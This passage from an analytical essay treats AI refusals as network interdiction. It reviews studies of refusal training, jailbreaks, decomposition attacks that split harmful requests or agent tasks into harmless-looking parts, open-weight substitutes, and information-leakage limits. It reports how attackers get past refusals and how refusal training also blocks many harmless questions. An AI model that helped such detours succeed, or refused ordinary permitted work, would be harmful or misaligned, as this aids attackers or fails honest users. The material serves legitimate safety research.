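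Lee and colleagues compared this with ordinary refusal training, with preference training (DPO), which rewards a refusal over an answer, and with several unlearning methods, which try to remove the knowledge itself. The table shows results on the multiple-choice tests for a 14-billion-parameter model, averaged over three runs.

| Method | Correct on hazardous questions | Correct on general questions |
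|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.2% | 79.7% |
| Token Inoculation | 17.9% | 74.2% |
| Ordinary refusal training | 1.9% | 47.9% |
| RMU, an unlearning method | 22.9% | 72.7% |
| NPO, another unlearning method | 44.8% | 50.3% |
| DPO | 37.5% | 44.9% |

Ordinary refusal training blocked more hazardous answers than Token Inoculation, but it also made the model refuse many more harmless questions. In the closest test of precision, the model refused 97 of 166 questions about ordinary virology after ordinary refusal training and 33 after Token Inoculation. Results for ordinary refusal training varied widely between runs, so the size of Token Inoculation's advantage is uncertain. Token Inoculation also had the best balance of safety and usefulness on four other models.

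The advantage was smaller when models had to write out their answers. With Token Inoculation, models refused 87.9% of hazardous questions and 30.1% of virology questions, compared with 94.7% and 48.2% with ordinary refusal training. With RMU, the model almost never refused and mostly gave wrong answers instead, but 13.8% of its responses to hazardous questions still contained usable details, about twice the share with Token Inoculation.

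To test their explanation, Lee and colleagues varied how many of the hazardous answers in the training data were correct, from 30% to 100%. Models that retained more hazardous knowledge refused more selectively, with a rank correlation of 0.54 over 24 runs. The correlation supports the idea but leaves a lot of the variation unexplained. The method also deliberately keeps dangerous knowledge in the model, so it offers no protection once someone has the parameters.

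### How close a refusal comes to cutting one arc

Refusals in these experiments were less precise than closing a bridge, which stops all the traffic on one road and leaves the other roads open. They missed some of the targeted requests and blocked some related ones. An interdiction model can represent this in the table Q, which lists how much each of the defender's decisions lengthens each arc. A refusal would have a large entry for the intended step and smaller entries for similar steps. In weighing a refusal, the defender would have to count every honest question it affects, even when the person asking never needed the forbidden answer.

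Most of the burden on honest users can come from refusals of questions other than the hazardous one. Suppose honest people ask 1,000 questions like the virology ones for every hazardous question. At the rates Lee and colleagues found for written answers, a model trained with Token Inoculation would refuse about 340 honest questions for each hazardous question it refused. With ordinary refusal training, it would refuse about 510. Refusing that many honest questions might be acceptable if the hazardous answer could contribute to a catastrophe, but a developer who counted only the honest people who wanted that answer would greatly underestimate the burden.

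Refusing to help with a step is most like removing a single arc from a network when the step is specialised, few legitimate users need it, and it differs clearly from what they usually ask about. The comparison is weakest when the danger comes from combining ordinary subjects. The developer also has to measure the effect of each refusal after putting it in place, whereas someone closing a bridge knows in advance which road it carries.

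## How attackers route around a refusal

Even a refusal that covers exactly one step may not stop an attacker. Interdiction models assume that the attacker sees the block and takes the best remaining route. Three groups of researchers have measured something close to this for language models by comparing how often a harmful task succeeds when requested openly with how often it succeeds by another route. All three groups fixed the attacker's strategy in advance, so their figures show how well one particular detour works, and a better one may exist.

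### Two models that fail separately

Jones and colleagues paired strong models that refuse harmful requests with weak ones that mostly comply. They gave each pair four kinds of harmful task: writing code with a deliberate security flaw, making explicit images, writing hacking scripts, and writing tweets to turn particular people against a politician. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are mainly of historical interest. The table shows one pairing for each of the first three tasks.

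| Task | Models | Better of the two alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed code | Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Explicit images in unrealistic settings | DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2.0% | 30.0% |
| Hacking scripts | Claude 3 Opus and Mixtral 8x7B | 10.8% | 21.5% |

The researchers tested the tweets only on people simulated by GPT-4. Combining two models improved the success rate by 5% when the tweets had to work on one person, and by 33% when they had to work on two people at once. The single-model scores include attempts where one model did every part of the task, so the gains come from having two models, not just from dividing the work.

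The jump from about 3% to 43% is the largest for flawed code, and it depends heavily on the weak model. Mixtral alone already produced flawed code 25.3% of the time, and adding Opus raised this to 31.3%. Opus therefore added 39 percentage points for an attacker using Llama and 6 for one using Mixtral. Replacing the strong model made much less difference. Llama with Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest model in that family, reached 39.0%, which is within the margin of error of the result with Opus. If Anthropic had withdrawn Opus and left Haiku available, an attacker using Llama would have lost very little.

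GPT-4 judged whether the code and scripts worked, while the researchers labelled the images themselves. An automatic judge makes mistakes, but probably not enough to explain a 39-point jump.

These results complicate the choice of which steps to refuse. The strong model refused a step that a weak model could already do, so the refusal hindered the attacker only slightly. The step that needed a strong model looked harmless, and refusing it would have hindered the attacker more but also turned away ordinary programmers. Jones and colleagues conclude that developers should test models in combination and repeat the tests after release, because each new model from any developer creates new combinations.

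They also point out that an attacker who could do the whole job alone gains nothing from this. The results apply to people who lack some skill or want to automate the work.

### Fifty questions that models refuse

Brown and colleagues define uplift as the attacker's success rate minus the weak model's. They needed questions on which this difference could be large, which meant that strong models had to know the answers but refuse to give them, and weak models had to be unable to work them out. They started from WMDP, an existing set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, and had GPT-4.1 rewrite the questions to be harder and more harmful. This produced 4,800 candidates, which went through three filters.

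1. Several strong models that were willing to answer had to agree on the answer. This left 4,042 questions.
2. Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which have stronger safety training, had to refuse the question. This left 1,227.
3. Weak open-weight models had to get the question wrong in at least four runs out of five. This left 50 questions in biology, along with some in cybersecurity.

The researchers then tested seven strong models on the 50 biology questions. They asked each question directly, with four published jailbreak methods, and with two versions of a decomposition attack, which splits a question into sub-questions and asks them separately. The table shows the share of correct answers for five of the models.

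| Model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Through sub-questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 45.3% and 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 41.6% and 46.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 52.0% and 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 79.3% and 82.0% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 82.0% and 81.2% |

GPT-5 answered almost none of the original questions but 48.3% of the sub-questions. Jailbreaks did poorly against it, so its training seems to have closed most of the jailbreak route while leaving the sub-question route open. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the two routes worked about equally well.

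In the first row, the rise from GPT-5's 1% when asked directly to about 50% overstates the attacker's gain, because refusals count as wrong answers. The questions are multiple-choice, and with four options, as in the original WMDP set, guessing every time would score about 25%. The weak model scored close to that, and it is the right baseline because the attacker already has it. If it scores 25%, the uplift is between 20 and 26 points, about half the rise in the first row. An attacker who knew the answers to between 27% and 34% of the questions and guessed the rest would do equally well.

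The baseline for this figure is low by design, because the third filter removed questions that weak models got right, and the attacker's weak model was one of those used for the filtering. The accepted answers are the ones strong models agreed on, and they may be wrong. With only 50 questions, a different draw could easily shift a score near 50% by about 7 points. The uplift is probably real, but its size on other questions is uncertain. Someone who can pick the right option may also be unable to complete the step in practice, as the laboratory trial with novices showed.

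Another test helps explain the gain. On ordinary WMDP questions, which models don't refuse, asking sub-questions gave worse results than asking directly, so an attacker would only use sub-questions to get around a refusal. GPT-5 would presumably have scored much higher than 50% if it had answered the 50 questions directly, since they were chosen so that strong models would agree on the answers. Its refusals therefore made the attacker's task harder, but not impossible.

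### Agents that carry out the parts

Kothamasu and colleagues tested agents that carry out tasks themselves, rather than only giving an attacker information to use. The agents worked in a simulated company with databases, file storage and messaging. The benchmark, DecompBench, covers eight kinds of harm, including data theft, financial crime and tampering with records. Seven agents were given each task twice, once as a single request and once split into a series of parts. The agents did not remember earlier parts, but their changes to the company's systems remained.

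Six of the agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and the open-weight GLM-5.3, refused between 88% and 96% of the whole tasks. When the tasks were split into parts, these agents refused at least one part in only 5.5% to 16.6% of cases, and their rate of full success rose from at most 2.8% to between 42.7% and 68.3%. The seventh agent, the small open-weight Qwen3-Coder-30B, had refused fewer of the whole tasks, and its success rate rose from 15.7% to 32.0%.

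As a baseline, the researchers gave the whole tasks to a small Llama model without safeguards. It refused none of them but also completed none, so on their comparison almost all of the success counts as uplift. That baseline seems too weak, because an attacker who could run the Llama model could probably also run Qwen, which completed 15.7% of the whole tasks. The other six agents' uplift over Qwen is between 27 and 53 percentage points. The researchers did not test GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed, and the uplift over that model could be much smaller.

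Refusals seldom caused a divided task to fail. They explained between 3% and 32% of the failures, depending on the agent, and the rest came from mistakes in carrying out the work. These mistakes will not necessarily disappear as agents improve. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 succeeded less often than the smaller GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, apparently because they overthought the tasks.

Kothamasu and colleagues built every task in DecompBench to divide into harmless-looking parts, and three safety filters rated about 97% of them as harmless. The benchmark is therefore a fair test of whether agents recognise a divided task, but it gives little evidence of how many real harmful projects can be divided this way. Some may contain a step that looks suspicious however anyone phrases it, and a refusal of that step would be harder to get around.

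### Sources that the developer does not control

All these detours use the strong model, but an attacker can also switch to another source. The length of the step then depends only on the fastest alternative. If a step takes 2 days with a developer's model, 3 with a rival's, 6 with an open-weight model and 15 with textbooks, an attacker who switches after the developer's model refuses needs 3 days.

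| Who refuses | Attacker's best source | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | The developer's model | 2 |
| The rival only | The developer's model | 2 |
| The developer only | The rival's model | 3 |
| Both | The open-weight model | 6 |
| Both, once an open-weight model needs only 3 days | The open-weight model | 3 |

The developer's refusal alone adds one day and the rival's alone adds none, but together they add four. Each company could reasonably decide from its own effect that refusing is hardly worth the trouble. The two refusals are like the arcs b-t and c-t in the eight-arc network, which are valuable only as a pair, except that in that network one defender could choose both. An interdiction model with a single defender and a single budget cannot represent two competing companies with separate budgets.

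The quality of the alternatives depends on the step. Anyone can use textbooks and search engines, but they don't adapt an explanation to the reader or find the mistake in the reader's work. Zhang and colleagues' novices were about four times as accurate with language models as with the internet alone, whereas the novices in the laboratory trial gained much less. For some questions, even a weak model is enough. Most of the models that Brown and colleagues tried scored above 80% on the chemical, biological and cybercrime questions in HarmBench, a widely used older safety test.

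Open-weight models are the alternative that developers can do least about. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a test by the non-profit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2, an earlier version of the model in DecompBench, refused none of the tasks in offensive cybersecurity or dual-use biology. GLM-5.3, as noted above, refused at least 88% of DecompBench's whole tasks. The versions and the tasks both differ, so it isn't clear whether the developer changed its approach. Such a change may not matter much to a determined attacker, because, as the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* warns, people with access to a model's parameters can often easily reverse its training to refuse.

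Open-weight models can also be cheaper to use. AISI compared the costs of pairs of models on cybersecurity tasks that both models solved every time. In one pair, Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $15 per task and GLM-5.2 about $6. In another, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents. If an arc's length includes money, switching away from a model that refuses might even shorten the arc.

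### How long the delay lasts

At least for a while, no open-weight model matches the newest capabilities of the strongest closed models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It was 64 days behind when its parameters were released on 4 November, and the lag grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. Other major open-weight releases since 2024 were 71 to 175 days behind when they came out.

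Open-weight models lag further behind closed ones in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that GLM-5.3 matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. AISI's tests put GLM-5.2 four months behind on short tasks and nearly seven months behind on long simulated attacks, so the lag varies with the kind of task even within cybersecurity. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models, though probably the best open-weight model at its release.

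These lags set a limit on what a refusal can achieve. Suppose a closed model first makes a step easy on day 0, its developer refuses to help with that step, and an open-weight model can do the same on day L. An attacker who reaches the step on day t can use a slower source, which takes d extra days, or wait for the open-weight model. Before day L, the refusal therefore causes a delay of at most

min(d, L − t)

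days, and after day L it causes none. Take a step that would need an extra year with textbooks. With a lag of 93 days, refusing to help costs the attacker no more than 93 days at the start and no more than 33 days two months later. In cybersecurity, with a lag of about 200 days, the corresponding limits are 200 and 140. The true delay could be less, because an attacker can work on other steps while waiting, which is the slack of a project network again.

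The delay on any particular step shrinks in this way even if the lag between open and closed models stays the same. It is hard to tell whether that lag is also shrinking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists an average of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, and Raschka's figure for December is back at three. AISI did find a narrower gap in cybersecurity than the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025, but it says this result does not predict how soon open-weight models will match the unusually large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026.

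The calculation needs two qualifications. A score on a general index is an average, so an open-weight model could match it and still be poor at the one step an attacker needs. The largest models also need expensive hardware, even when their parameters are available. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card take up to a year to match the best ones. An attacker who runs everything at home might have to wait that long, but one who can rent computing power would not.

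If the lags stay near their present size, refusals mainly keep attackers from what the newest models have added in the last few months. A refusal that made sense at a model's launch may protect nobody by the following year, while still inconveniencing some honest users. A developer would have to keep checking its list of refusals against the best open-weight models, dropping some entries as well as adding new ones.

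### When one supplier closes and another stays open

An event in June 2026 nearly tested what happens when a single source disappears. On 12 June the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both for everyone, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. A Reuters story carried by Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), reported that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models.

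The order did not cover OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus argues that the order therefore did little for national security, while depriving American defenders of one of their best tools for finding software flaws. In an interdiction model, this corresponds to using a large budget to delay the attacker only briefly.

That may well be right, but the evidence is thin. The claim that GPT-5.5 was comparable comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in making it, and it covered only the capability shown in one reported jailbreak. The commentary also cites AISI tests in which GPT-5.5 completed a simulated attack on a company network in two of ten attempts, and an earlier Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, did so more often. GPT-5.5 was therefore a real substitute, though perhaps a weaker one. None of these accounts shows what the order's targets did while it was in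 force.

The government withdrew the controls after nearly three weeks. The commentary takes this as a sign that they were hard to sustain while similar models remained available, but other explanations are possible. Anthropic had agreed to additional safeguards, and the commerce secretary's statement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, referred to a new evaluation of the risk that the models would be diverted.

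### What a delay is worth

A refusal can still be useful when the attacker has substitutes for what was withheld. The shortest-path model assumes that the attacker always completes the route, however long it is, but real people run out of time, money or interest. Suppose eight people want to cross the eight-arc network and would give up if the trip took more than 5, 6, 6, 7, 9, 12, 30 and 30 days, respectively. With nothing blocked, the trip takes 4 days and all eight complete it. Blocking s-a raises it to 8 days, and four give up. The best pair of blocks raises it to 20 days, and only two complete it.

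So a delay of a few days can help a lot if many attackers are close to giving up, and not at all if they are all far from it. None of the studies above measured the point at which attackers give up. The less committed ones probably drop out first. For common harms such as petty fraud, losing them could still prevent most of the damage. For a catastrophe that one person could cause, a developer would be more concerned about the two who remain.

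Detours also fail more often than the headline figures suggest when a project needs several of them. If an attacker needed three correct answers of the kind that Brown and colleagues tested, and had a 50% chance of getting each one, the chance of getting all three would be about one in eight, assuming that the failures are independent. The attacker might not know which answers were wrong. But guessing, with a 25% chance on each answer, would give one chance in 64, so the strong model would still make success eight times as likely.

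Delay can also help defenders. AISI describes the lag in cybersecurity as a period for preparation, in which defenders with access to the strongest closed models can act before attackers get similar ones without safeguards. Four to seven months could be enough to find and repair many software flaws. Defenders need to be able to use the models during that time, so a refusal that applies to everyone would waste part of the time it gains. The weakness must also be one that people can repair within a few months. An elderly person's trust in a plausible caller can't be repaired that way, so delaying a swindler may only postpone the fraud.

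## When knowledge leaks by degrees

The interdiction models described so far assume that an attacker has either completed a step or not, but people often gain knowledge gradually. Suppose a rare orchid grows in one of ten valleys, and the rangers keep its location secret because collectors would dig it up. A collector can ask which valleys have chalky soil and which stay damp in summer. Hikers and farmers ask the same questions. No reply gives the location, but each reply makes some valleys more likely than others.

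Glukhov and colleagues developed a theory of attackers like this collector, whom they call inferential adversaries. They measure an attacker's success by how much more confident the attacker becomes in a forbidden conclusion, regardless of what the model's outputs look like.

### Measuring a gain in confidence

Let p_before be the probability that the attacker gives to the forbidden answer before questioning the model, and p_after the probability afterwards. The leakage is

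p_after × log(p_after / p_before)

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

| Belief before | Belief after | Logarithm of the ratio | Leakage in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.98 |
| 0.001 | 0.009 | 2.20 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The belief grows ninefold in each of the first two rows, so the logarithm alone, a standard measure of information, is the same for both. Multiplying it by the final belief separates them. A collector who is 90% sure of a valley will dig there, while one who is 0.9% sure still has almost no idea where to look. The measure does not count false confidence, so a collector who becomes certain of the wrong valley adds nothing to the leakage.

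The result depends heavily on the starting point. If a trip to the library would have raised the collector's belief from 0.1 to 0.8 anyway, the model contributes 0.9 × log(0.9/0.8), or 0.11 nats, rather than 1.98.

In the published experiment, Glukhov and colleagues drew on 744 hazardous multiple-choice questions that safety filters had flagged. Small attacking models gained more information from a larger, guarded model by sending it up to six narrower questions than by using an established jailbreak. In an earlier, smaller version, one attacking model gained an average of 0.95 nats per biology question by this method and 0.43 with the jailbreak. The method also did better in chemistry (0.48 against 0.32), but that difference could easily be chance.

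### Capping the total

The theory sets a limit on expected leakage, which is leakage averaged over the model's possible responses and added up over all the forbidden answers. Glukhov and colleagues call a rule "information censorship" if it keeps expected leakage under the limit for every attacker in a specified group and every set of k questions they might ask.

Nobody could check every set of questions, since a million possible questions already make about 500 billion pairs. The researchers therefore limit each response separately, to ε nats, and prove that

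total leakage ≤ kε + Σ I(yⱼ ; y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁ | a)

Here yⱼ is the response to question j, a is the answer to the harmful question, and the sum runs from j = 2 to k. Each term measures how much information a response shares with the earlier ones once a is known. If the responses are independent given a, the sum is zero and the total is at most k times the limit for one response.

One way to meet the limit for a single response comes from a survey technique for sensitive questions, called randomised response. The model's real response reaches the user with probability t, and otherwise the user gets a safe reply, such as an empty one. The probability is

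t = ε / (leakage of the most revealing response)

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1.

Suppose a developer allows a total leak of 1 nat, expects at most 100 questions from any attacker, and can ignore the dependence term. The limit is then 1/100 = 0.01 nats per question. If the most revealing response would leak 0.5 nats, then t = 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so users get a real answer 2% of the time. An attacker who asks 100 questions of the most revealing kind gets two real answers on average, which together leak the permitted 1 nat.

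However, the chance that this attacker gets at least one real answer is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. If one answer is enough to do the harm, most such attackers succeed even though the average stays within the limit. To keep the chance of any real answer down to 1%, the developer could give real answers to only about one question in 10,000.

The dependence term also matters most in the attacks that motivated the theory. Suppose the collector has narrowed the search to two valleys, exactly one of which is chalky, and has no idea which of them holds the orchid. The collector asks which valley is chalky and whether the orchid grows on chalk. Neither answer alone makes either valley more likely, so kε can be zero, but together they reveal the location. The dependence term therefore accounts for the entire leakage of log 2, or 0.69 nats. Because randomised response is based only on the leakage from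 single responses, it would set t to 1, and the model would answer both questions every time.

### What the cap costs honest users

The first of two theorems that Glukhov and colleagues prove about usefulness concerns randomised response. If the safe reply is worthless to honest users, those users keep a fraction t of the model's usefulness on every question where the developer applies the mechanism. In the example above, they keep 2%. Withholding the other 98% of answers would exceed the highest refusal rate that Weidener and colleagues measured on harmless protein-design tasks. The developer could apply the mechanism only to dangerous subjects, but would first have to decide which questions concern those subjects.

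The second theorem covers every mechanism that keeps to the limit. It treats honest users as people who also want to infer the answer to some question, and measures usefulness by how much a response teaches them:

usefulness ≤ ε + H + P

- H is how uncertain the honest user's question would still be for someone who knew the answer to the harmful one.
- P is how much the response teaches the attacker about permitted conclusions.

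The inequality holds for every harmful question and every attacker in the group, so whichever combination makes H + P smallest sets the limit.

For a hiker who wants a bus timetable, H is large because the orchid's location doesn't help predict when the buses run, so the theorem hardly restricts the answer. For a botanist who wants to study the orchid where it grows, H is zero. If every valley counts as a forbidden conclusion, P is zero too, and the botanist can learn at most ε. With ten equally likely valleys, the full answer contains log 10, or 2.30 nats, of information, so if ε is 0.01, the botanist can learn less than half a percent of it.

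This result is severe but applies to a narrow group. A mechanism that can't tell collectors from botanists can't withhold a fact from collectors and still give it to botanists. How much usefulness a developer would lose depends on how many honest users are like the botanist and how many are like the hiker, which a theorem can't determine.

### What the developer would have to know

To apply the limit, a developer has to know what attackers believe before they ask, because the same response can leak very different amounts to people with different starting beliefs. A response that multiplies the odds on the forbidden answer by 81 takes someone from a probability of 0.1 to 0.9 and leaks 1.98 nats. It leaks only 0.32 nats to someone who goes from 0.001 to 0.075, and 0.67 nats to someone who goes from 0.5 to 0.99. Glukhov and colleagues handle this by taking the worst case over a group of possible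 starting beliefs. The developer can answer very little if that group is broad, but narrowing it may leave out the attacker who matters. *Statistical Privacy* (2025) considers a precise analysis of an attacker's gain hopeless when the prior information can take any form, even for databases, which are much more orderly than human knowledge.

The developer also has to find the most revealing response. *Preventing Inferences through Data Dependencies on Sensitive Data* (2022) points out that checking for perfect secrecy, where a response reveals nothing about the secret, is complete for a class of problems believed to be harder than NP, even for simple databases. A limit of ε is looser, so that result does not apply directly. But a question to a language model can be any text, and it is hard to see how anyone could compute which question would draw out the most revealing response. A developer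 could use tests to estimate how much that response reveals, but then the guarantee would be only as good as the tests.

The bound for k questions also assumes that all of them are chosen before any answers arrive. Suppose ten wardens each know about one valley. A collector who learns from the first answer which warden looks after the orchid needs only one more question, but a collector who had to choose every question in advance would need to question all ten. Real attackers adapt in this way, and the attacking models in Glukhov and colleagues' experiment did too, asking their questions in two rounds. The theorem therefore doesn't strictly cover the attack that the paper introduced.

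The proofs also rely on a less visible assumption. They combine the model's responses and the attacker's beliefs in one joint probability distribution, which is correct only if each response is as likely as the attacker expects. Suppose a collector thinks there is a 10% chance that the orchid is in the third valley, where it really is, and asks about that valley directly. The collector expects a "yes" with 10% probability, which would leak log 10 = 2.30 nats, and a "no" with 90% probability, which would leak nothing about that valley. The expected leakage is 0.23 nats, which is within a cap of 1. But the rangers know where the orchid is, so an honest answer is certain to be "yes" and to leak all 2.30 nats. A developer whose model has the correct answer should probably care about the 2.30 figure.

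### When a refusal gives the answer away

Randomised response works only if the safe reply reveals nothing. This holds when chance alone decides who gets that reply, but most refusals depend on what the answer would have been or what the question is about. If a ranger says "no" to questions about nine valleys and declines to discuss the tenth, the collector can infer that the tenth is the one to search.

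Database researchers ran into this problem in their work on query auditing. A statistical database holds private records, such as salaries, and answers questions about groups of people. The total payroll is harmless, and so is the total for everyone except Ann, but subtracting one from the other gives Ann's salary. An auditor therefore checks each new question against all the earlier ones and refuses to answer if the combined answers would reveal someone's record. A developer would need something very close to this to defend against decomposition attacks, but the auditor has the advantage of knowing exactly what the secrets are.

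Even so, the auditor has to allow for what users already know. Shmatikov, in *Query Auditing*, a set of university lecture slides, gives three sums over four secret numbers:

x + y + w = 1, y + z = 1, x + z = 1

If the numbers can take any value, many solutions fit the answers, and users can't work out any of the numbers. If users know that every number is either 0 or 1, the only solution is that x and y are 0 and w and z are 1.

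Another of the examples, which Shmatikov credits to Kobbi Nissim, shows how a refusal can leak information. A user learns that three numbers add up to 15 and asks for the largest, but the auditor refuses to answer. If the largest were above 5, the auditor could have answered safely, because the user wouldn't know which of the three it was. The auditor has reason to refuse only if all three numbers are 5, so the refusal reveals them.

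A refusal can also reveal protected information when combined with a harmless answer. Suppose three numbers lie between 0 and 100, and the auditor must not let anyone determine any of them to within 1. It refuses to give the sum of the first two, so the user can infer that both are very close to 0 or both are very close to 100. It then reports that the second and third add up to 50. The second number can't be close to 100, so the first two lie between 0 and 1 and the third between 49 and 50. An auditor that tracked only its answers would miss this.

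One remedy is simulatable auditing, which Shmatikov takes from a 2005 paper by Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim. The auditor decides whether to refuse using only the earlier questions, their answers and the new question, all of which the user already has. The user could have predicted the refusal, so it provides no new information. However, this method leads to more refusals. After giving 15 as the total of three numbers, a simulatable auditor must always refuse to name the largest, because an answer of 5 would reveal that all three are 5. It refuses even when the numbers are 1, 4 and 10 and answering would be safe. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* proposes a different remedy, in which the auditor works out what each refusal reveals and counts that as part of the user's knowledge from then on.

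For a language model, the nearest equivalent of a simulatable rule is to decide whether to refuse based on the question alone. A filter that blocks dangerous draft answers breaks this rule, because the refusal depends on text the user hasn't seen. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) found that two models' refusals revealed whether a request contained part of a hidden secret, while a third model's did not. Models can also state a secret directly. In *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026), 52 of 895 adversarial trials ended with a protected value in the model's final answer, and in 27 of those the model quoted the value while refusing the request.

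These tests concerned short secrets that the model had in front of it. Refusing a broad technical question reveals much less, usually only that the subject is sensitive. The danger is greater when an attacker has a short list of candidates and the model discusses every one except the right one. A developer can prevent this by having the model refuse to discuss any of the candidates, as the ranger could decline to discuss all ten valleys, but this again adds to the burden on honest users.

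Query auditing also has practical problems. *The future of statistical disclosure control* (2018) lists the work of tracking past queries and the possibility that several users will pool their answers. The mechanism of Glukhov and colleagues treats every question alike, so it needs no record of past queries, but users can still exceed the cap by pooling answers. If the mechanism allows one person 1 nat over 100 questions, ten people who each ask 100 questions can get 10 nats between them. Enforcing a cap on total disclosure therefore requires recognising which questions are part of the same effort.

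### Blurring answers instead of refusing

Instead of refusing to answer, statisticians can return the true answer plus a random error, as described in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2016). This method is the basis of differential privacy, which requires that adding or removing one person's record change the probability of any response by at most a factor of e^ε. One person can change a count of smokers by at most 1, so with ε = 0.1 a typical error of about 10 is enough to meet this requirement. A count of 40,012 is as useful to a health official as the true count of 40,000, and it reveals almost nothing about whether a particular resident smokes.

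Differential privacy avoids several weaknesses of the theory for language models. Its guarantee holds whatever the attacker already knows about the other records, so nobody has to specify prior beliefs. The limits for k separate responses add up to kε, with no dependence term, even if the attacker chooses each question after seeing the last response. Glukhov and colleagues hope their work will lead to a shift in AI safety like the one differential privacy caused in privacy research.

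Differential privacy hides facts about individuals and deliberately lets general facts through. Under its definition, a study that shows smoking causes cancer does not violate a smoker's privacy, even though it reveals something about the smoker's health. A developer, however, usually wants to withhold a general fact, such as how to do something. A small error in a population count hides each person in it and leaves the count useful. But an error large enough to make an explanation of a technique useless to an attacker would normally make it useless, or dangerous, to an honest reader.

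### Facts spread over several agents

*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) tests defences for cases where no single agent holds the sensitive fact. In one simulated organisation, one agent can look up customers' names, another their purchases and a third their insurance claims. Someone who questions all three can work out that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, has been monitoring his own heart. The 119 scenarios cover harmful inferences like this one and harmless ones that also need several agents' answers. The attacker, the language model Qwen3-32B, received a correct plan in advance, so the results approximate what a well-prepared attacker could extract.

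In the simplest defence, each agent reasons step by step about the request and knows only its own table. In a fuller version, it also has a list of sensitive combinations and a history of past queries. The "theory of mind" defence adds an estimate of what the person asking already knows. In self-voting, one agent considers the request several times and refuses if it votes to refuse even once. In the collaborative defence, the agents pool their histories and refuse if any one of them objects. The results table gives the percentage of harmful inferences blocked, followed by the percentage of harmless ones that succeeded.

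| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 31.1 / 68.9 | 34.1 / 65.9 | 70.5 / 63.6 |
| With list and history | 29.8 / 64.4 | 39.1 / 73.9 | 92.1 / 64.0 |
| Theory of mind | 88.8 / 57.1 | 96.6 / 52.9 | 94.2 / 61.6 |
| Self-voting | 97.1 / 57.4 | 92.7 / 61.0 | 81.1 / 65.6 |
| Collaborative | 86.5 / 70.2 | 89.9 / 69.7 | 88.0 / 66.3 |

With step-by-step reasoning alone, Qwen let through 68.9% of both harmful and harmless inferences, and Gemini let through 65.9% of both, so neither model was telling them apart. Giving GPT-5 the history of past questions as well as the list raised the share of harmful inferences it blocked from 75.9% to 92.1%, with almost no increase in the share of harmless ones blocked. Adding the history did not help Qwen, so it seems to help only a model that can work out what the questions would reveal together.

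Patil and colleagues conclude that collaboration gives the best balance. It does for Gemini, but on the average of the two percentages, self-voting was slightly ahead for Qwen and the list with the history for GPT-5. Differences of a point or so mean little with this many scenarios. The best combination of model and defence blocked the harmful inference and allowed the matching harmless one in only 61.8% of pairs.

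Every defence except plain reasoning also relied on information about which combinations were sensitive. A company can list the sensitive combinations in its own records. The developer of a general-purpose model would have to list sensitive combinations of technical knowledge, which is about as hard as mapping misuse pathways. Agents within one organisation can also pool their histories, whereas competing developers mostly don't.

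### A cap in place of blocked arcs

Under the leakage theory, the developer would limit how much the attacker may learn and preserve as much usefulness as possible within that limit. This reverses the interdiction problem, in which the developer limits the loss of usefulness and hinders the attacker as much as possible. The solution would be a rule for responding to any question, with a cap on what all the responses together may disclose, rather than a list of steps to refuse.

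The main advantage of a cap on leakage is that it doesn't depend on listing the attacker's routes. In the eight-arc network, leaving out one arc could make the best plan worthless. A valid cap would cover every route that runs through the model's answers, including those nobody had thought of. It also accounts for partial answers, since a vague reply leaks less than a precise one.

But estimating the dependence term still requires much of the map. A developer has to know how pieces of knowledge combine to tell whether a set of harmless answers adds up to a forbidden one, as the two facts about chalk did, and the arcs of the network were supposed to record those combinations. Ignoring the term makes the cap easy to calculate but removes its protection against decomposition attacks.

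The cap also measures only belief. An attacker who is 90% sure of the right method may still need equipment, money and years of practice to use it, and a leakage of 1.98 nats doesn't indicate how long that will take. Path lengths are hard to estimate, but they are in units that matter to the attacker. The cap doesn't cover what other developers' models disclose either.

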